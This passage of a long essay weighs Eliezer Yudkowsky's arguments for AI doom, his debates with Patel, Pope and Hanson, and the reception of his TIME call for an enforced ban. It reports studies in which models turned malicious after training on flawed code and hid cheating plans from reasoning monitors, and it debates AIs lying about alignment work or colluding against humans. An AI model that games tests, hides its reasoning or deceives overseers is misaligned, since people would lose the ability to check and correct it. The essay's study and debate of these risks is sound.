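Pope also disputed Yudkowsky's guess on Bankless that a system trained to predict people might come to like easily predicted imitations of them. He replied that language models predict text but don't have prediction as a goal. Similarly, our brains constantly predict what we are about to see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make that easier. He later admitted that this claim about humans was slightly overstated, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings.

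The distinction between a model's skill at prediction and its wants is a good one, but it also undermines easy optimism. If we can't infer what a model wants from how well it predicts, we can't infer it from the kindness of the characters it writes either. Neither man could say what would happen once developers trained such models to pursue goals over long periods.

Later research partly supports both views. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a chatbot to slip security flaws into code also made it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. The model evidently had more than one character available, as Yudkowsky said, but the one that emerged resembled a human villain more than an alien.

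Yudkowsky left some room for the hopeful view. More than two and a half hours into the Patel interview, he described a plan of his own. Developers would train a model to recognise people who are kind and argue validly, filter its training text accordingly, and try to make that character control the whole system rather than serve as a mask over it. If they didn't push its intelligence too far, they might get "a genuine ally". Patel found this fairly compelling and asked why it didn't raise the odds of survival even to 1 percent. Yudkowsky said the plan was essentially his own fantasy from 2003, and that the people running the laboratories had shown no sign of thinking this way. At least part of his pessimism was therefore about the developers' competence.

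### Would a machine with strange goals leave room for people?

Even if training did produce an alien goal, Patel asked, why did it have to exclude people? He suggested that a machine whose goal was to predict human text might keep humans around as a source of data. Yudkowsky replied that with the humans gone, it would no longer need to predict them. He thought Patel was inventing elaborate motives just to reach a happy ending, and that every added detail made such a story less likely. That last point is elementary probability, since two things together can't be more likely than either one alone.

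When Patel was asked to name three goals, or even one, that would leave people flourishing, he suggested that an AI might keep us in a zoo, then took back the word "zoo". His better example was the spruce tree. He argued that humans have been generally intelligent for hundreds of thousands of years, have no special concern for spruces and cut plenty of them down, yet spruces are still here. He expected them to be around millions of years from now, even if people became much smarter.

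Yudkowsky compared this to shooting an arrow and then drawing the target around it. He said spruces would last if some people specifically wanted them to. He also asked which spruces Patel had in mind, whether they would keep their diseases, and whether future people would prefer giant sparkling ones with rockets. He said an AI that kept humans for its own reasons might keep them as they were 50,000 years ago, make them live the same day over and over, or decide that bacteria were just as good. Patel granted that Yudkowsky had won this exchange.

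He answered the objection about flourishing, since an AI that didn't care what people wanted would be unlikely to bring it about by chance. The spruce does give some reason to doubt that extinction is certain, because it has lasted a long time beside a powerful species that mostly ignores it. But it may have survived because humans can't yet use every acre, and many other species have already disappeared, so the example isn't a reason to feel safe.

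### Could one system outrun all the others?

Yudkowsky's scenario needs an AI that pulls so far ahead that nothing can oppose it. Hanson thought this unlikely. According to the summary that Bankless published with the episode, he considered a civil war among several AIs more probable than domination by one, and he saw AI regulation as a greater threat than AI itself.

The economic case for expecting many rival AIs is strong. Technology usually advances through many small improvements made in different places, and competitors copy what works. A company that is slightly ahead seldom becomes all-powerful before others react. If AI followed this pattern, an AI that turned on its owners would face other AIs of similar strength, whose owners would have good reason to stop it. Yudkowsky answered that AI would break the pattern once it could design better AI than people could, because a small lead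 would then grow by itself.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this since 2008. Yudkowsky told Patel that Hanson had expected many separate systems, each built by hand for its own field and full of human knowledge, while he himself had expected a carefully designed system that would learn from data. Developers instead took a simple design and made it larger. Yudkowsky thought this outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, and that the real winner was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. This is one side's account, and it concerns how general AI systems would be. They turned out to be very general, but several companies built them at about the same time, which fits Hanson's view of competition.

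Pope questioned Yudkowsky's use of the game of Go as evidence for a sudden leap. He said that DeepMind could probably train a program in about a second to sort lists better than any person, and that nobody would find this alarming. Narrow skills often improve suddenly, while broad competence improves more smoothly. A computer can also play millions of games of Go and score each one exactly, which it can't do with scientific discoveries.

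When Yudkowsky asked for Pope's strongest point, Pope chose his objection to a remark about self-improvement. Yudkowsky had said on Bankless that the Go programs advanced fast even though, unlike people, who get smarter over a lifetime, they didn't get smarter as they ran. Pope had replied that models do get smarter during training. Yudkowsky wrote back that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him. He had meant that GPT-4, once trained, learns nothing lasting from being used.

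Pope accepted the correction and added it to his piece, but argued that the claim was still wrong. He said developers choose to separate a model's learning from its use. DeepMind could have had its Go program update itself after every move, and OpenAI could let GPT-4 learn during a conversation, though this would cost more and would let malicious users corrupt the model. Researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and these hadn't rapidly overtaken other systems.

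This was the most productive exchange between the two because it ended in a testable claim. Pope showed that continuous learning is already a known technique. But techniques can perform poorly for years and then start working at a larger scale, as neural networks did, so its early results don't rule out a later jump.

Patel also objected that if each new generation of AI needs another billion-dollar training run, a system can't improve itself quickly or in secret. Yudkowsky thought that a smart enough system would find a way to improve without such expensive runs. However, he admitted to both Patel and Fridman that GPT-4 had come closer to general intelligence than he thought its method could, and that he hadn't expected AI to linger near the human level, as it then seemed to. When Patel asked whether such a period might give people time, Yudkowsky said it might last a year and asked what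 they would do in that year to avoid dying in the next.

*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that great confidence in a sudden leap was already unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, because its defenders hadn't yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slower path. When others published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to them. The record so far favours the slower path, since several companies still had systems of roughly similar strength in late 2026. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens after AIs outdo people at building AI, so a close race before then doesn't refute it.

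Even if Hanson is right about rivals, people might not be safe. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that several superintelligences could bargain with one another and leave humans out. The hosts raised a similar possibility in their summary when they asked whether we might end up as the AIs' pets.

### Could AI help solve alignment?

Yudkowsky argued that an AI couldn't be trusted with alignment research, partly because people couldn't check its work. Patel objected that in most fields it is much easier to check an answer than to find one, so people could let an AI propose alignment methods and keep only the good ones.

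Yudkowsky agreed about most fields. If an AI predicts how a protein folds, a laboratory can test the prediction with X-rays. But he argued that the test that matters for an alignment method comes after the system is powerful enough to kill you. The AI might correctly predict how its method will perform on every weaker system, win everyone's trust and still be wrong, or lying, about the strong one. He compared this to an investment adviser who shows you a small model that works perfectly and assures you that the real fund will behave the same way.

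Yudkowsky also said that effective altruists had spent ten years trying to decide whether to believe him or Christiano. Both men were human and, he believed, honest, yet people still couldn't tell who was right. He saw no reason to expect better judgment about an alien that might be lying. Patel thought the comparison was unfair because neither man had offered a finished method that others could inspect. When asked about having the AI supply a mathematical proof, Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could state the theorem would already have done 99.99 percent of the work. If the AI wrote the theorem too, people would have to trust its explanation of what the theorem meant.

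This is Yudkowsky's best argument on the subject, but it covers less than he wanted. It shows that nobody could fully check a guarantee about a superintelligence in advance. Much alignment research involves smaller claims that people can test now, such as that a tool detects a planted lie. Yudkowsky made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, because others can verify its results. He suggested prizes of $10 billion or even $100 billion for it, but complained that the work was slow compared with the rapid progress of AI.

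Patel hoped that people might catch a scheming AI because language models do much of their thinking in words. Yudkowsky first treated this as a desperate suggestion, then mentioned that MIRI had once tried to build on the same idea. Its Visible Thoughts Project aimed to collect examples of people thinking aloud, so that models trained on them would do the same. He called the approach a small ray of hope, but said that a model able to predict how a person plans must be able to plan internally, whether or not it writes the plan down.

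Later evidence partly supported both of them. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model's written reasoning often revealed plans to cheat on coding tests. When they penalised the model for writing down such plans, it mostly kept cheating but hid them.

Patel also doubted that a clever assistant would scheme. He gave the example of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was brilliant and ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had doubts afterwards, but he did what the government asked and didn't secretly turn the project to his own ends. Yudkowsky replied that Oppenheimer had lacked the opportunity, not the desire. He said nobody can design an atomic bomb that gives its designer the moon, but an AI asked to design a stronger AI could make the new AI loyal to its designer. Patel doubted that Oppenheimer would have done such a thing even if he could. Yudkowsky answered that in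 that case Oppenheimer was aligned with humanity and there was no problem to solve. Patel said they were going in circles.

Patel and Yudkowsky had each assumed what the other wanted him to prove. Patel assumed that an AI of about human intelligence would have roughly human motives, and Yudkowsky assumed that it wouldn't. Whether AI can help with alignment therefore depends partly on the earlier question about human text.

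Yudkowsky often says that alignment needs the "security mindset" used in computer security, the habit of assuming that a clever opponent will find any weakness. Pope thought this was the wrong model for training. A defence that stops 99 percent of attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt, but a training method that produces good values 99 percent of the time doesn't face an attacker. Users do try to trick a finished chatbot into misbehaving, but the chatbot doesn't usually try to trick itself. Pope's argument seems right unless training has already produced a deceptive system, which would itself be an opponent. Pope agreed that a catastrophic failure would create such an opponent, but thought that developers should aim to avoid creating one. Yudkowsky has the same aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve than Pope does.

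About two and a half hours in, Patel suggested asking an AI to help improve human brains instead. Yudkowsky, who had been recommending this for hours, thanked him. He hoped that much smarter people could solve alignment themselves, and he later put the chance that such a project was technically possible at over 1 percent and perhaps over 10. He still expected everyone to die, because he didn't think governments would halt other AI work, make an exception for this project and carry it out well. By this point the two were closer on the technology than they had sounded, and they differed more about how much the world would have to get right.

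### How can anyone be so sure before the event?

About two and a half hours into the interview, Patel began listing his reasons for putting the probability of doom below 50 percent. The interview's length was useful here, because the two of them then argued for most of an hour before finding what they really disagreed about.

Patel began by saying that he distrusted reasoning from first principles that ended in wild conclusions. He thought we should expect the world to stay roughly as it is unless there were very strong reasons to think otherwise. Yudkowsky said that what Patel called normal was a brief flash in a universe 13.8 billion years old. Patel objected that a theologian could defend the rapture in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that the rapture breaks the laws of physics, so Patel changed the example to tiny self-copying machines that turn the whole world into goo.

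Yudkowsky then asked Patel whether, in the long run, the universe would be full of things that copy themselves, as life does now, or of intelligent things that design other intelligent things. Patel said the latter. Yudkowsky replied that Patel therefore already believed in a change that would sweep away everything he called normal, and that his suspicion of wild conclusions should lead him to reject this belief too. Patel called this a really good point.

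It is a good point against a blanket rule, but it doesn't establish extinction, because humans or their descendants could be among the designers. Patel noted that it left open how and when the change would come.

Patel raised the problem again by imagining an economist who announces that a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years. Asked what his theory predicts in the meantime, the economist says that many paths are possible but they all end in collapse. Patel wouldn't believe him, and he thought Yudkowsky's theory had the same weakness, because it predicted catastrophe but made no smaller predictions about what would happen first.

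Yudkowsky answered by asking what was wrong with a person who says they have a 50-50 chance of winning the lottery because either they win or they don't. Patel said that this person had the wrong distribution over outcomes, and that a person who gives even odds of a good or a bad outcome from AI lacked a good theory of what the possible outcomes were. Patel had just demanded that such theories be proven through detailed predictions, and no theory had predicted exactly what GPT-4 could do. Yet he clearly didn't think that ignorance meant even odds in a lottery. Yudkowsky said, "It is all about the space over which you're uncertain."

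Yudkowsky and Patel's main disagreement was about where to start. Yudkowsky started from all the goals a mind could have, or all the ways matter could be arranged, and nearly all of them leave no place for people. On that basis, a person who claims to know nothing should expect doom, and survival is the surprising prediction that needs evidence. Patel started from the present world and what people know about how developers train these systems, which makes doom the surprising prediction.

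Neither starting point is the neutral one, because spreading your belief evenly over the possibilities gives different answers depending on how you describe them. Suppose all you know about a factory is that it makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If you treat all side lengths as equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2. If you treat all volumes as equally likely, the chance is 1/8, because a cube with half-metre sides has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre. To choose between these assumptions, you need to know something about how the factory works.

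The reasoning behind the lottery comparison works for lotteries because we know how the organisers draw the numbers, but Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about how training selects an AI's goals. Yudkowsky told Patel that an alien who had watched 10,000 civilisations build AI could predict where training leads, and that people were guessing much more blindly. That is a good reason for Patel not to feel safe, but it also gives Yudkowsky a reason to doubt that he has chosen the right space of possibilities, and so to be less than nearly certain of doom.

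Pope found a related problem in Yudkowsky's rocket analogy, in which a first-time builder's mistakes are unlikely to make the rocket fly better. He pointed out that Yudkowsky was the outside critic who says the rocket is bound to fail, not the engineer building it. If the critic turns out to be wrong about rockets, the rocket is more likely to fly. When Patel asked Yudkowsky whether his near-zero odds of survival allowed for errors in his model, Yudkowsky repeated the analogy. Pope's criticism seems correct as a point about evidence, since someone who believes a conclusion because of many arguments should be less confident in it after losing one.

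Patel wanted some record by which to judge the forecast. Yudkowsky refused to give probabilities for particular years, saying such numbers only made him think worse. He also pointed out that anyone who bets against the world ending wins every time until it ends, so you can learn nothing from a perfect record of such bets. Patel replied that two theories of how the world works should still lead to different predictions about something before the end. Much later in the interview, Yudkowsky said that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path, and that some good theories predict little in advance. Darwin's theory, for example, mostly explained animals that people had already seen, whereas Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune. Patel thought our understanding of intelligence was closer to what the Roman poet Lucretius understood of evolution when he hinted at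 natural selection, long before Darwin.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a later critique of the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, repeats the complaint. It objects that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could prove false. This objection doesn't fit everything Yudkowsky has said. He told Patel, for example, that there was a better than even chance that GPT-5 wouldn't end the world. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the world didn't end, but most of his critics expected the same, so the outcome doesn't help decide between his view and theirs.

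Yudkowsky and Christiano had searched hard for a question on which their views led to clearly different predictions. The best they found was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent, while prediction markets stood at about 30 percent when Patel asked. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that had reached a gold-medal score.

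Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it should double the odds that Yudkowsky's view of AI progress is right rather than Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. In the units of his "dignity" post, that is one bit of evidence. This evidence is about how fast AI improves, and the two men hadn't found a similar bet about what a superintelligence would want.

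## What did the TIME article demand, and how was it received?

In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky told readers what governments would have to do if he was right that AI doom was nearly certain. Interviewers mostly asked him whether he was right.

### The letter he wouldn't sign

He was responding to the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called for a halt of at least six months. They warned that AI able to compete with human intelligence could pose profound risks to society, and that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. The institute ended the letter by looking forward to a "long AI summer".

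The letter is dated 22 March but made news a week later. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that it had more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and some heads of AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The number of signatures later passed 31,000.

Yudkowsky respected the signers and thought a six-month pause would be better than none, but he refused to sign because he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". While the signers worried about AI that could compete with people, he worried about what would happen once AI surpassed them, and thought a laboratory might reach that point without noticing. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its state at the time, and he guessed that making a superhuman AI safe, merely in the sense that it wouldn't kill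 everyone, could take at least half as long, which is about sixty times the length of the proposed pause.

He also thought it wrong to ask for less than he believed necessary. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the extinction risk, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and thought such people deserved to know how bad the situation was.

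Yudkowsky was a little hard on the signers, who had asked for a pause of *at least* six months. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Taken literally, that condition would mean a pause with no fixed end, which is close to what he wanted.

### What he asked governments to do

Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, gives a short version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he called this the obvious result. He told readers to picture an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed, and compared humanity's chances to those of the eleventh century at war with the twenty-first.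 In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a later essay on the same proposal, he recalled that TIME had given him one day to write the article because it had to be topical.

The most personal passage is about a message from Yudkowsky's partner. She wrote to him on 16 March that her daughter Nina had lost a tooth, and that she had felt overwhelmed seeing GPT-4's test results on the same day. Yudkowsky wrote that when people in the field were grieving because they thought a daughter wouldn't get to grow up, the time for political manoeuvring over a six-month pause had passed. The story shows that he was sincere, which some readers doubted, but it adds nothing to his argument.

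Companies train large AI models on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), which are specialised and expensive chips. Ideas and code are easy to copy, while a big cluster is hard to build and hard to hide, so most of his demands concern the chips. He wanted governments to:

- stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries
- shut down the large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold
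- cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years
- make international agreements at once, so that the work couldn't simply move abroad
- enforce the ban even against countries outside the agreement, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike"

He might have allowed one exception, for AI trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

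The cap has to fall because algorithms improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, governments would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its starting value over three years to stop laboratories from building more capable systems than it originally allowed. If this continued, the cap would eventually reach the level of hardware that many firms and universities own, and monitoring a few large clusters would no longer be enough to enforce it. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the cap, didn't say how large a "large" training run was, and set no test for ending the ban. These omissions are understandable in a short magazine article, but any government that took up the idea would have had to settle these points first.

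He also wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. This ranking follows from his forecast that superintelligence would leave no survivors, since a nuclear war would probably leave some.

This was a change from the Bankless interview, in which he had put any hope in a technical solution and cited an anti-AI treaty backed by nuclear weapons as something the world would never reach. In an explanation quoted in a reader's comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he said he had thought such policies hopeless at the time of the interview because he hadn't yet seen how people would respond to the episode. Two days after the TIME article came out, he wrote that he still didn't expect governments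 to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die.

### How the airstrike became the story

Yudkowsky mentioned an airstrike once, as a last step against a country that defied an international ban. Futurism filed its report under the words "ai expert bomb datacenters". It quoted the airstrike sentence accurately but also wrote that Yudkowsky had called for a shutdown "by any means necessary", a phrase he hadn't used. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* went further and said he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that wouldn't stop their research.

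Other outlets put less emphasis on the airstrike. Business Insider led with Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down". BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) opened with the extinction forecast and described him as "not some random Cassandra". Even the Futurism writer, who mocked the passage about Nina, concluded that someone who had spent his life on the subject might be worth hearing.

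On 31 March Yudkowsky published a clarification saying that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on anyone. He said he meant that the allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre in a country outside the agreement with conventional weapons, even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. The "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the other side would start one. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

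He is clearly right on this point, and the Vice report misstated his proposal. Its headline is harder to dismiss, because he did put preventing human extinction from AI above preventing nuclear war. But the headline compares nuclear war with "developing advanced AI" rather than with everyone's death, as he did, which makes his preference look mad to anyone who doesn't share his forecast.

His complaint about the other phrase is weaker. In the 2026 essay he accused some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, of lying when they quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters". He had never used those words, so anyone who put them in quotation marks invented a quotation. But the phrase is a fairly accurate paraphrase, since destroying a building by airstrike means bombing it. It misleads because it leaves out the conditions. He was writing about what states that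 had already agreed on a ban should do if a country broke it, but someone who saw only the two words could easily think he wanted people to attack data centres now.

The treaty he had imagined on Bankless also gave the nuclear version some basis. When someone later reminded him of the example, he said he had forgotten it, took it back and apologised.

### Was it a call for violence?

Many of the loudest critics online called the article a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied the day after it appeared that all politics rests on force. A government that passes a law, he said, will jail people who break it and may shoot them if they try to escape. He said that states that want an effective treaty may have to impose sanctions that starve families, or fight a war. He credited George Orwell and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to be honest about such consequences. He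 said critics were free to argue that his treaty wasn't worth the force it would take, and that he had been frank partly to help them do so.

He still saw an important difference between lawful and unlawful force. He gave the example of a city councillor who enforces zoning rules that Yudkowsky thinks are bad. The rules are ultimately backed by force, but anyone who shot the councillor and then accused the councillor of violence would be misusing the word. In the 2026 essay he explained the difference in terms of predictability. Lawful force comes from a few known sources, under rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it, for example by paying their taxes.

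This refutes the charge that he was urging readers to attack anyone. If supporting an enforceable law counted as a call for violence, so would supporting taxes or a police force, and the phrase would be too broad to be useful.

The comparison with ordinary treaties is a weaker defence of the airstrike. States keep most treaties without the threat of war, because they value their reputation, want the other parties to comply too, or fear economic sanctions. Treaties also normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky wanted the allies to strike countries that hadn't signed. He conceded that this would be extraordinary, but offered a precedent in Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, beneath *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that the Osirak strike broke international law and had no treaty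 behind it. The reader thought Israel had been right to attack, but called Yudkowsky's proposal "an unprecedented sanctioning of force".

The reader's point matters because Yudkowsky's defence relied on the word "lawful". A country that never agreed to the ban could predict the strike and avoid it by obeying, which satisfies his later definition. But a gangster's violence isn't lawful just because he announces his terms and people can avoid it by obeying him. The general observation that laws rest on force can't justify the strike. A better justification is self-defence, on the ground that a data centre in one country could kill people in all the others. That argument is respectable, but it depends on the forecast being right, or at least likely enough.

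### Would his forecast justify lone attackers?

Other critics argued that if Yudkowsky really thought AI companies were about to kill everyone, he would support attacks on them. If he didn't, they said, then either he didn't believe his own forecast or someone who did believe it would conclude that attacks were justified.

Yudkowsky had condemned private violence on Twitter that February and did so again in his replies to critics, but the TIME article doesn't mention it. He gave his fullest answer in the 2026 essay, written after someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argued that an attack would not prevent extinction. If one company closed, others would hire its researchers and buy the chips. If one researcher died, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. Blocking one coal plant slightly reduces global warming, he argued, but stopping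 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little, not save 5 percent of humanity. He compared the idea to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is.

Several readers who agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion found gaps in his argument. One pointed out that no attacker would think the puppy comparison applied to him, because he would believe he was removing one of the causes of the disease and so gaining time. Another said that calling violence useless invites the question of whether it would be acceptable if it worked. Yudkowsky had already said on Twitter that it would not be, and linked to an old essay of his on why the ends don't justify the means among humans.

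The claim that a short delay is worthless also fits badly with his own idea of "dignity", which holds that even a small gain in the odds of survival is worth working for. If delay gives researchers more time to solve alignment, it should be worth at least a little. His case is stronger when he argues that violence would worsen the odds by frightening the public and the politicians whose agreement a treaty needs. He wrote that, statistically, nonviolent movements succeed more often. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, who pooled experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. These experiments are good evidence that peaceful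 campaigning helps, but not that violence does much harm to a cause. They also tested only reactions to protests, and an attempt to burn down a man's house may repel people far more.

According to another commenter, the criminal complaint quotes the attacker as saying that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". The same commenter had heard that two activist groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, rejected his interest in violence. The quote doesn't mention Yudkowsky or TIME, so it doesn't show that the article played any part. Still, it shows that the critics' worry was reasonable. A person can accept that AI is about to kill everyone without accepting the further argument that attacking people is wrong and wouldn't help, and TIME's readers got only the first claim.

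### Would enforcing the ban start a war?

The Vice reporter objected that an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on one in Texas, would start a war. Two months earlier, the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon merely for flying over its territory. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers to imagine the threat reversed, with China telling the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or lose its data centres in Silicon Valley. The critic saw under a 1 percent chance that Washington would comply. It would suspect a bluff, fear further demands, hide its data centres and probably speed up its AI work, so the threat would raise the risk of war without lowering the risk from AI.

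Yudkowsky had a different situation in mind, in which the great powers already agree and only one country holds out. He thought the danger then would be leaving their intentions vague, since both world wars had begun partly because governments were unclear about what they would fight over. If Britain, America and China were ready to destroy a computing cluster in Russia, he argued, it would be safer for Russia to know this beforehand.

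His supporters added that diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and that Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 hadn't led to wider wars. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from these cases about how Russia would respond. The critic also noted that countries this worried about AI would have many gentler tools, such as cutting off a holdout's supply of chips. Another worry was that if the allies had promised to strike any hidden cluster, anyone able to fake evidence of one, perhaps including a hostile AI, could start a war.

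How much risk of war is worth accepting depends on the size of the danger from AI. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone without a ban, *q* the chance with one, and *r* the extra chance of nuclear war that the ban brings. Let *h* be how bad such a war would be, as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. Leaving aside other costs, such as the lost benefits of AI, the ban is worth it if

*p* − *q* > *r* × *h*

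Suppose that a nuclear war is half as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks a ban would lower the chance of extinction from 99 to 50 percent should accept it even if it raised the chance of nuclear war by up to 98 percentage points. Someone who thinks it would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 percent should accept an increase of at most 10 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Yudkowsky could find his proposal obvious while other people who took the danger seriously found it reckless. By the same reasoning, the milder pessimists could still support a ban backed by force if it carried much less risk of war.

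### The White House briefing

On Thursday 30 March, the day after the article appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at the White House press briefing. According to the official transcript, he began with the pause letter, telling the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asking whether it would. She replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, already dealt with a number of the concerns in the letter, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate the government's approach.

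Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI was warning that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she would agree that this didn't sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She repeated that there was a "comprehensive process", a phrase she used five times in all. He asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. She said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, mentioned the process again, and moved on with "Thank you for the drama."

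Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...*, dated the briefing to Friday, but Fox News reported that it was on Thursday. The transcript supports Thursday, because Jean-Pierre refers to the president's Friday trip to Mississippi as "tomorrow". Asher also wrote that she was responding to a letter from MIRI, which had not written one. The mistake is understandable, because Jean-Pierre answered a question about Yudkowsky's article by saying that the White House had seen "the letter". She never responded to Yudkowsky's demand for a ban. Fox News then asked the National Security Council for its view of a moratorium and had received no comment more than a day later.

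People at the White House briefing treated the question about extinction by AI as light relief, and anyone who watched the clip could easily think that officials were laughing at the end of the world. Some of the laughter was surely at Doocy's deadpan manner, and the question before his had been about baseball. But the reporters also spent much of the briefing on Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained, and on a school shooting in Nashville. The next reporter returned to Gershkovich, calling his case "a little more serious topic".

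Doocy did not name Yudkowsky or mention airstrikes, though the most quotable line came from Yudkowsky's article. He asked about the letter first, and it had so many famous signatures that somebody would probably have asked about AI that week even without the article.

### Breakthrough or damage?

Some supporters saw the briefing as a breakthrough, because a claim that had barely spread beyond a few internet forums a year earlier had come up in front of the national press. Others on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the clip to the film *Don't Look Up*, as the Bankless hosts had done with their own interview. One member was encouraged that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had begun following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

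Another member sent the article to four friends who had no ties to the movement and didn't work on AI. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought the experts' fears were reason enough to slow down drastically. Another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. These reactions suggest that the article didn't automatically put ordinary readers off, but only a proper survey could show how reading it affected public opinion.

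Those who thought the article had done damage mostly worried about credibility. They expected Yudkowsky to alienate people who sympathised with alignment research but also hoped that AI would improve the world. The timing was especially bad for effective altruists, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed in a fraud scandal less than five months earlier. Members had since been warning one another not to justify extreme acts with calculations about the greater good, and now a prominent ally was asking governments to risk nuclear war. His defenders answered that he had recommended a policy to governments and hadn't taken any extreme action himself. Some also thought that radical demands make moderate ones look more reasonable.

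One sympathetic commentator would have asked for the same international ban but left out the two sentences that critics quoted most, on the airstrike and on the risk of nuclear exchange. He admitted that boldness had helped to get the article into a White House briefing, and that it was hard to tell which bold parts had helped. Doocy quoted only the extinction forecast, so the forecast could apparently draw attention without the military details. Futurism and Vice built their stories on those details, which gave hostile writers their headlines. But Yudkowsky believed that a ban without enforcement would fail, and critics would certainly have asked him how he meant to enforce it, so leaving out the two sentences would probably only have delayed the argument about force.

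### The proposal since 2023

By 2026 MIRI had published a draft treaty, and Yudkowsky described the plan in calmer terms. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* proposes gathering the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres, which companies could use only under international supervision. The aim is to halt AI progress well before superintelligence. In TIME he had wanted to shut down the large clusters altogether, so this version leaves more room for people to keep using the AI they already have.

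He also describes talking to politicians who had proposed a national ban on new data centres until there were sensible regulations. He told them a superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that he might have influenced them.

He hasn't softened his position on enforcement. His example is now North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end its government, but he would accept the risk.

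This case is easier than the one in the Vice report, because a weak country faces two superpowers that agree. The threat might well work there. It would be useless if China or the United States refused, and the ban would then depend entirely on persuasion.

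## How did the TED talk go, and did the delivery hurt the message?

Three weeks after the TIME article, Yudkowsky made the same case on stage at the TED conference in Vancouver, which ran from 17 to 21 April 2023. He had six minutes, no slides and almost no time to prepare. He told the audience that AI was moving so fast that he had learned on Friday that he needed to be there, and he tweeted about giving the talk the following Tuesday.

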